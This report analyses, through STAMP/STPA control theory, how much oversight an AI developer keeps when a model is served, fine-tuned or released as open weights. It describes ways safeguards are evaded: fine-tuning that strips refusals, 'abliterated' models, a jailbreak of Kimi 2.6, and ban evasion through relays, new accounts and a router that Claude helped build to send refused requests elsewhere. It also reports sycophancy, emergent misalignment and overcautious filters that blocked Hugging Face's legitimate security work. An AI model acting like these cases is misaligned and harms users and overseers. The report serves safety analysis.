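# Where a developer's control over an AI model ends once others can host, fine-tune or download it

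## Control structures and the ways a model can be released

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. The developer produces the weights through long and costly training, after which anyone with the files and enough hardware can run, copy or change the model. Some developers keep the files and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, which makes it a closed model. Others release an open-weight model by putting the files online for anyone to download, whether or not the training data and code are also public. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, a developer may let customers train variants of a model without giving them the files, or may place a copy with a cloud company under contract.

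These arrangements differ in who can monitor the model, who can change it and who can switch it off. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can do all three. In releases closer to open download, some of these powers pass to another company or to the user, and some are lost altogether. Researchers have recently begun to analyse such cases using a vocabulary that safety engineers developed for aircraft and other hazardous machinery.

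### Safety as a control problem

The vocabulary comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an account of how accidents happen by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). STAMP starts from the premise that accidents also happen when every part does what its designer wanted, whereas older methods of analysis look for the part that broke. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as a parked car does on a ferry. The device disabled the rental cars on board, nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked, and the problem came from their combination, which neither company had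 designed.

Driving in traffic is a simple example of all the parts of the model. The driver is the controller, the term for any person, organisation or program that can act on a process to keep it within safe limits. The moving car is the controlled process. One of the limits, or safety constraints, is a minimum distance to the car ahead. Pressing the brake is a control action, and the speedometer and the view through the windscreen provide feedback, which is information about what the process is doing. The driver uses this feedback to form a process model, a picture of the speed, the state of the road and what the car ahead will probably do, and acts on it even when it is wrong. Thomas (2018) adds a control algorithm, the rule a controller uses to choose an action based on what it currently believes.

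According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur because the process model is incorrect. Missing feedback can make it incorrect. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator software left out the dip, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Giving the pilots that feedback was a better repair than installing stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

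The same lecture notes sort unsafe control actions into four types, which the driver can illustrate:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The car ahead stops and the driver does not brake.
- The controller gives an action that is itself unsafe, such as braking hard on ice.
- The action would be safe, but it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The driver brakes after the gap has closed, or changes lane and then checks the mirror.
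- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The driver's foot leaves the brake while the car is still rolling.

Few controllers work alone. The police, the licensing authority and the legislature are all above the driver, each with its own actions and sources of information. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic control. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so a controller above the airlines has to keep them apart. A control structure is a hierarchy like this, in which control actions go down and feedback goes up.

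System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method based on the model. In Thomas (2020), the analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, then draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and finally works out the scenarios that could cause them, such as a failed sensor or a controller's false belief. Defining the purpose means naming the losses (real-world outcomes the analyst wants to prevent) and the hazards (system states that can lead to losses), and deciding where the system ends and its environment begins.

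The choice of system boundary determines what analysts can find. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer that uses an AI agent to write code internally. They based this developer on companies' public documents and set the system boundary at the boundary of the company. They left out society's losses because society is a higher-level stakeholder, and mixing its losses with the company's would make the analysis too diffuse to yield requirements. Their list of losses includes the loss of intellectual property, and they note that its theft may amount, for society, to uncontrolled proliferation, but they don't explore this further. Their analysis doesn't cover what happens to a model once its weights are outside the company, whether a thief took them or the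 developer published them.

Some control loops are also incomplete where the developer still has control. In the public record, Carlucci and colleagues found an authority to pause or restrict a deployment but no named person or body that holds it, though they allow that an internal owner may exist. They also found a 30-minute delay in monitoring and questioned whether that is fast enough for an agent that acts quickly. If it isn't, the response would come too late, as it does when the driver brakes late.

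Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start instead from a single generic control loop. They consider a system to have escaped control once it leaves its safety constraints. They list several cases that their framework does not yet fully cover, including systems with no single controller. A widely circulated open-weight model seems to be such a system.

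### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Running a finished model to get an output is called inference. It requires the weights and a computer with enough memory to hold them, which is a real obstacle for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes at one byte. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the one-byte version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $25,000. The processors would therefore cost at least $200,000 or so, before servers and electricity. *Beyond Release* argues that release and access are different, because a model can be free to download and still too expensive for a university department to run.

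The processors are less of an obstacle than their purchase price suggests, because users can rent them and because other people make smaller versions of large open-weight models, which can run on hardware that the originals can't. Compression reduces the number of bytes per weight. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, with 8 billion weights, that runs on a personal computer.

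Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. A model made this way, or by merging, compressing or otherwise altering an existing one, is a derivative. Full fine-tuning of the large Llama model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what its weights occupy at two bytes each. Techniques such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, though the resulting model sometimes performs worse.

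Developers also use fine-tuning for safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they mainly rely on human demonstrations and ratings to train a model to be helpful and avoid harm. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is then stored in the same weights as its capabilities, and anyone who has the weights can train the model again. Other safeguards, such as input and output filters and monitors that look for signs of misuse, are separate from the weights, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

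### From internal use to open download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The scale has become a common reference, but two of its levels matter less for control. Staged release means moving through the other levels over time. A fully open model is a downloadable one whose training data and other components are also public, which helps researchers a great deal but changes little about who can run the model. To analyze control, it helps to divide the middle of the scale more finely, by who has the model's files.

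| Way of release | What outsiders can do | Who physically holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | The developer |
| The developer's own service | Send requests and receive outputs, through a website or a programming interface (API) | The developer, in its own or rented data centres |
| Fine-tuning service | Also train a variant on their own data | The provider of the service, usually the developer; it keeps the customer's variant too |
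| Cloud partner | Use the model through a cloud company's service | The developer, and the cloud company on its machines under contract |
| Gated download | Run, copy and change the model after the developer approves them | The developer and every approved recipient, plus anyone to whom a recipient passes the files |
| Open download | Run, copy and change the model without asking | Anyone who wants them |

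The most important change in the table comes with gated download. Before that step, the developer can name every organisation that has a copy and has a contract with each. Gating preserves some of this control, since the developer still chooses the first recipients. Solaiman considers it a useful barrier but an unreliable technical mechanism, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients send the weights to someone else. The developer also gets less feedback, since it can track what users do with an API, but misuse of a downloaded model is hard to trace.

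People can also use an openly downloadable model without holding its weights. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on one's own hardware; self-hosting, which can also mean a rented cloud machine; and managed hosting, where another organisation runs the infrastructure. A customer of a managed host sends requests and gets answers, much as with a closed model, without handling the weights. The company that holds them, called an inference host, runs the model on its own computers and sells access to the outputs. It can install filters and block accounts, and the developer may have no part in the transaction.

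A released model can thus have several controllers. Bengio and colleagues write that cloud providers, developers and the platforms that host models each have distinct opportunities to manage risk, but that these parties share limited information, which makes it hard to tell which risks matter most. In STAMP's terms, feedback between the controllers is weak or missing, and each controller works from an incomplete process model.

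### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

All this matters more because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the two on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months. The group's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

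The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often reach open-weight models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

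In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight model AISI tested for cyber capabilities was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it lagged by almost seven months, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions from these figures about capabilities other than cyber.

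Later estimates disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the successor model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, based on tighter export controls and new defences against distillation, but a projection deserves less weight than the measurements. Three to seven months seems a fair summary of the gaps measured in 2026, with the higher end more likely for cyber.

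The lag is roughly the time for which a new capability exists only in models that their developers can still monitor and withdraw. AISI calls it preparation time for defenders, and stresses that the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up the ability to do either on release. A model can also be dangerous without matching the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 using security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

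## What a developer can do to a model it serves itself, and what publishing the weights takes away

When a developer serves a model itself, every request comes from an account, and all requests and answers pass through the developer's computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that identity checks on customers, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers deploy the model all depend on this arrangement. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and gives up this arrangement whenever it publishes weights.

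The table lists the developer's control actions, the feedback that each one needs, and what happens to it once anyone can download the weights.

| Control action | Feedback it depends on | Does it survive publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit or refuse a customer | Identity, location and payment details | No. Anyone can get the files, and the developer does not learn who they are. |
| Ban an account | Signs of misuse, and clues that link one account to others | No. A downloaded copy runs without an account. |
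| Limit how much a customer can use the model | A count of each account's requests | No. Only the user's hardware sets a limit. |
| Filter inputs and outputs | The text of requests and answers, which a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks as it passes | Only as an offer. The developer can publish its filters, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. |
| Log and investigate use | Stored conversations and account records | No. Any logs belong to whoever runs the copy. |
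| Patch the model or its instructions | Complaints, usage signals and new tests | Only as an offer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it. |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The same signals, compared with those for the earlier version | No. Users keep whatever version they have. |
| Withdraw the model | Evidence that the model is too dangerous to keep in service | In part. The developer can close its own service and take down its own files, but existing copies still work. |

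The last column describes copies on other people's machines. A developer can still sell access to a model after publishing its weights, and it can still take every action in the table on that service. But a customer who loses an account there can download the same model and keep using it. Downloaded copies include the model's refusal training, but users can undo it.

### One release that OpenAI could take back and one that it could not

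In 2025, OpenAI released a model update that it soon regretted and, a little over three months later, a model that it could not recall. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use these releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show how publishing a model's weights changes a developer's options.

The first was an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored early usage and user comments over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions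 a provider places before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

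OpenAI had collected plenty of feedback before the launch, but most of it was misleading. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. In STAMP's terms, the company launched the update because its process model was wrong, and wider use corrected it within days. OpenAI could then act on what it had learned, because GPT-4o in ChatGPT ran from files on computers that OpenAI controlled, and replacing those files replaced the model for everyone who used it there.

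The second release was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published with a smaller model on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access after release. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other organisations would build the systems around the models and make their own safety decisions. The larger model takes up 60.8 gibibytes, and OpenAI compressed it to run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a small company can keep a private copy on one server. Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that stores model files for download).

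Suppose OpenAI had discovered a flaw like April's in gpt-oss-120b on the weekend after its release. It could have recommended a new system prompt, but whoever runs a copy writes its system prompt. It could have published a corrected model, but, as Bengio and colleagues note, the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. It could also have asked Hugging Face to delete the files. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from a hub a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compare the options OpenAI would have had, without claiming that gpt-oss-120b needed a recall. Their comparison explains why the company did so much of its safety testing before August.

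### A misuse investigation on a closed service

A rollback corrects the developer's own mistake, but misuse by customers calls for different actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes these as a cycle in *Threat Intelligence*. Its staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to work out who is responsible, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the safeguards, and share the findings with governments and others where relevant.

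Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. One began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and escape the immune system. Such research can lead to vaccines as well as weapons, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges.

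The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States to hide where it came from. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies, and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It does not allege that the researchers meant harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

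If the platform had run a downloaded model instead, the investigation would probably never have begun. The platform would have had no reason to install the classifier, and without a blocked request, nothing would have alerted the developer. The developer would also have had no stored conversations or account records to examine and no account to ban. It could have shared information only if someone else had discovered the work and reported it. It could have improved the safeguards in its next model, but not in the copy the platform already had.

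In a similar case from the same report, a user in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, then connected the software to another model that the user ran on an internal network. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the user but could do nothing about the other model. It apparently knew the model existed only because the user was also working with Claude.

### What the developer no longer learns

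On the day of release, the developer of an open-weight model knows the model mainly through its own tests. That knowledge may be very good, but it starts to go out of date as soon as other people fine-tune the model, connect it to search engines and other tools, or build it into products. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or agent capabilities. A developer can do this for its own changes, but it does not hear about most of the changes that others make.

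The loss of feedback also affects later decisions. A company that has served a model for six months can use what it has seen to decide whether the next one needs stronger safeguards, while a company that has only published weights must rely largely on tests and news reports. Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect sources of information for such a company: publicly hosted derivatives, warnings and incident reports that organisations share, and misuse of comparable models on closed services.

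Public derivatives are the easiest to study because the developer can download and test them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to a technique for making a model stop refusing requests. The listings are strong evidence that people want such models and know how to make them, but much weaker evidence of harm, because they don't show who uses a model or for what. The developer also sees only the derivatives that people choose to share. It can try to recognise its own model in others' products by building in a fingerprint, or mark the model's outputs with a watermark, but Tse and colleagues warn that both are harder to maintain when users control the weights.

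Incident reports can be much more specific, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem and telling the developer. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Mindgard manipulated the model's system instructions and got it to respond as if it were running in a secure test environment. The model then produced information about bomb-making and chemical weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it alerted Moonshot and got no answer. Even if Moonshot had answered promptly, fixed its own service and trained its next model differently, people who had already downloaded Kimi 2.6 would have kept the version that Mindgard tested.

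Closed services provide the most evidence about misuse. Anthropic has published an analysis of how people used 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The developer of an open-weight model with similar skills can reasonably assume that people try the same things with its model. But misuse of private copies is probably worse than these accounts suggest. The operators of the chikungunya platform built a mechanism that redirected requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them, and people who expect a refusal or an investigation have a good reason to avoid closed services. Tse and colleagues accept that indirect evidence leaves a gap, but value it for revealing kinds of misuse that the developer might not have considered.

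### Where control over a served model falls short

The developer of a closed model can take every action in the table, but these actions often achieve less than their names suggest. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of the bans, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers who used the platform continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, which means that the content of conversations is not kept and an investigator has much less to examine. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected sensitive requests to more permissive models, because the operator described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

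Filters can block legitimate work or let risky work through. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the application was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered. This was by design, because Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these were skilled researchers working on new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good from bad uses of such research, and wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

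Safeguards can also make the opposite error and block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The block was itself an unsafe control action, and Hugging Face could get around it only because other developers had published their models' weights.

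Even so, imperfect filters can reduce the help a model gives. A researcher planning experiments on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but the estimate is plausible because neither model could do expert-level biology.

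Anyone who can open enough accounts can get around limits on each account. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train its own models, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. These figures warrant some caution because they come only from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba.

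A provider also knows little about its customers' customers. Tse and colleagues observe that closed providers can monitor requests and enforce rules but see little of what happens downstream. In one of Anthropic's fraud cases, a studio in China used Claude to play thousands of invented people on more than 20 dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service. No single conversation showed that the apps advertised the invented people as human or how the studio made money from them. Users who developed weapons created a similar problem by splitting their work into many sessions, so that no single session revealed its purpose.

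A ban does not take back what the model has already produced. Anthropic shut down the accounts of a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline and without Claude. Nor does a ban take back answers that another company has already collected for training. Anthropic reports that a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire dangerous capabilities even if few of the answers are about dangerous subjects, and that it does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

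## What the developer still controls in a closed fine-tuning service

In a closed fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, the provider trains a variant of the model on its own computers, and the customer uses that variant through the usual service. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the method suits tasks such as classification, nuanced translation and generating text in a specific format.

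The customer can influence the model's behaviour but doesn't possess the model. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference list of commands, includes commands to create, pause, resume or cancel a training job, list the versions the job produced, and grant or withdraw permission to use them, but none to download the weights. The customer therefore can't run the fine-tuned model elsewhere, and loses it when the provider withdraws it.

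The provider keeps nearly all the control it has over any model it serves, but it knows less about each customer's fine-tuned variant. It ran its safety tests on the original model, and a variant may behave differently. In STAMP's terms, every training job can make the provider's process model (its understanding of the system it controls) wrong, and the provider has to correct it through checks before and after the job.

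### Before and during training

OpenAI ran its fine-tuning service as a self-serve platform until it began closing the service in May 2026. Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure, and requires a subscription. Access to some models is narrower. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-5 as a private preview. Microsoft also lets ordinary users in the customer's organisation train a model but allows only owners to deploy it. This helps the customer supervise its own staff but gives Microsoft little information about the customer. The entry requirements in both companies' guides are mostly technical, such as a minimum of ten examples, and neither guide lists an inquiry into the customer's purpose.

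The provider then screens the training data. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that an automated check begins when the customer starts a job, not when it uploads the file, and that the customer can reuse a file that has passed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the data exceeds a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer is not charged and gets a message naming the categories.

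Customers can't see exactly where the limits are. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a file that the fine-tuning service rejected as unsafe even though every example had passed OpenAI's public moderation tool. According to the rejection message, either too many examples broke OpenAI's policies or the file attempted to create outputs that would break them. OpenAI may judge the file as a whole or apply a stricter standard than the public tool does. Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to evade, but honest customers have to guess what to fix.

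A developer can learn less from screening the data when a customer uses reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies questions and a program, called a grader, that scores the model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's documented screening covers the datasets, but much of what the model learns depends on the grader, so a reviewer who reads only the questions may be unable to tell what behaviour the training will reward.

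During the run, the customer chooses the base model, the method and a few settings, and the provider does the rest. Both companies let customers pause a job on an OpenAI model and use the version produced so far, but only after that version passes a safety evaluation.

### Why screening the examples is not enough

Two experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service showed that a provider can't judge a tuned model from its training data alone. Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the first in October 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and did their own tuning of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Before and after tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and they reported the share rated 5, the most harmful.

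Some of the training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 33.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 18.8% for Llama. A filter for harmful examples could not have prevented this, because harmful examples were not the cause. A customer could weaken a model's safety training in the same way without intending to or noticing.

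Deliberately harmful data did more damage with far fewer examples. In a policy brief on these experiments, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that ten explicitly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The tuned model also complied with kinds of requests that were not in its training data. Stanford HAI suggests that the training removed guardrails and exposed behaviour the model was already capable of. People who intend harm can also write training data that moderation tools don't flag.

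*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) later explained part of this fragility. It found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Further training can easily change those words, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from them. Tuned models kept more of their safety when a constraint held their opening words close to the original model's. In a closed service, only the provider can add such a constraint, because it runs the training. The two companies' guides describe checks before and after the run, but no constraint of this kind.

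In a second experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the tuned model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others offered dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

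The broad change did not appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the insecure code therefore seems to have mattered, since the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The misaligned model still refused many harmful requests, unlike a model that had merely lost its safeguards.

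OpenAI researchers followed this up a few months later in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They found patterns of activity inside the affected models that were associated with the misbehaviour, especially one that resembled a toxic character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired the models. OpenAI suggested that such patterns could give early warning of misbehaviour during training. A provider is well placed to look for them because it has the weights of every variant, while a customer can see only the answers.

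The two experiments call for different tests. To find the damage that Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured, a provider has to send the tuned model harmful requests and count how often it complies. That test would miss much of what Betley, Tan and colleagues found, because their model often refused harmful requests but misbehaved when asked innocent questions. In both cases, reading the training examples one by one doesn't show how the model will behave afterwards, so the provider has to test the tuned model itself.

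### Tests of the tuned model

At the end of every fine-tuning job, OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has an unpublished pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of its answers in any category fail. The customer learns which categories failed and can change the data and try again.

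Microsoft also tests the model before it allows deployment. Its system simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training data. The thresholds are fixed, and a customer's own content filter settings don't affect them. As part of this evaluation, Microsoft stores only whether the model can be deployed, not the training data. This protects customers' confidential data but leaves less for an investigator to examine if the model later causes harm.

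These tests are a sensible response to the first experiment, although neither company's guide cites it as the reason for them. They are less clearly suited to the second. A model that hides security flaws in its code fits none of Microsoft's four categories and doesn't clearly fit any of OpenAI's 13. Whether the tests would detect the broader misbehaviour depends on the questions they include. A model that talks about enslaving humans when asked for its view of the future will probably pass a test that covers only weapons and self-harm.

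A fixed threshold helps against gradual change. Both companies let customers further tune a model they have already tuned, and a series of small steps might weaken its safeguards more than any single step would. But each new variant has to pass the same test, so the damage can't build up past the threshold in the categories the test covers.

The provider can also get the test wrong. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed the safety tests after training on data and settings that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Blocking a harmless model does much less harm than releasing a dangerous one, but the customer can't inspect the test or the model's weights and has to rely on the provider to notice the mistake.

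OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well. This makes sense because only the customers know which instructions and tools they will combine with the model. The law may not divide responsibility for the result the same way the service divides control over it.

### Monitoring, suspension and retirement

A tuned model that passes the checks before deployment becomes available through the same programming interface as OpenAI's other models, so the company can still ban the account, limit its use or filter inputs and outputs. The fine-tuning guides concentrate on those checks and describe no routine retesting of variants already in use. OpenAI could still retest them, for example by testing every variant it stores when researchers discover a new kind of misbehaviour.

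Repairing a flaw is harder in a fine-tuned model than in the original. OpenAI undid the sycophantic update to GPT-4o by replacing that version for everyone. A customer's variant was trained from a particular version of the base model, so correcting the base model doesn't correct the variant. Someone has to repeat the customer's training on the corrected base model and test the result. The provider can immediately improve the filters around the variant or stop serving it.

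In *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but if safety or compliance concerns require a faster schedule, it gives as much notice as it reasonably can. Tuned versions shut down with their base model, so OpenAI decides how long they remain in use, even if a customer paid for the training and supplied the data. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

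### OpenAI's wind-down and Microsoft's longer schedule

OpenAI is now closing the whole service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On 2 July it also barred those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

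*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email to developers explaining the decision. According to OpenAI, newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and written instructions are now cheaper and faster than training, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted reasons don't mention safety. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for building around models and so has an interest in the idea that training matters less. Still, the explanation is plausible, since customers can often get a particular format from a capable model by describing it.

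The promise to keep serving tuned models did little to protect customers who used the models still open to fine-tuning. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model tuned on the last possible day will run for about a week. The notice was three months, half the usual minimum for generally available models, and the schedule includes no reason for the shorter notice. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer had asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and another had expected six months' warning.

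Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, though mainly to existing customers. Its June 2026 schedule has one date for when training ends and another for when Microsoft stops serving tuned models. The table compares that schedule with OpenAI's.

| Base model | OpenAI stops serving tuned versions | Microsoft's existing customers can train until at least | Microsoft stops serving tuned versions |
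|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

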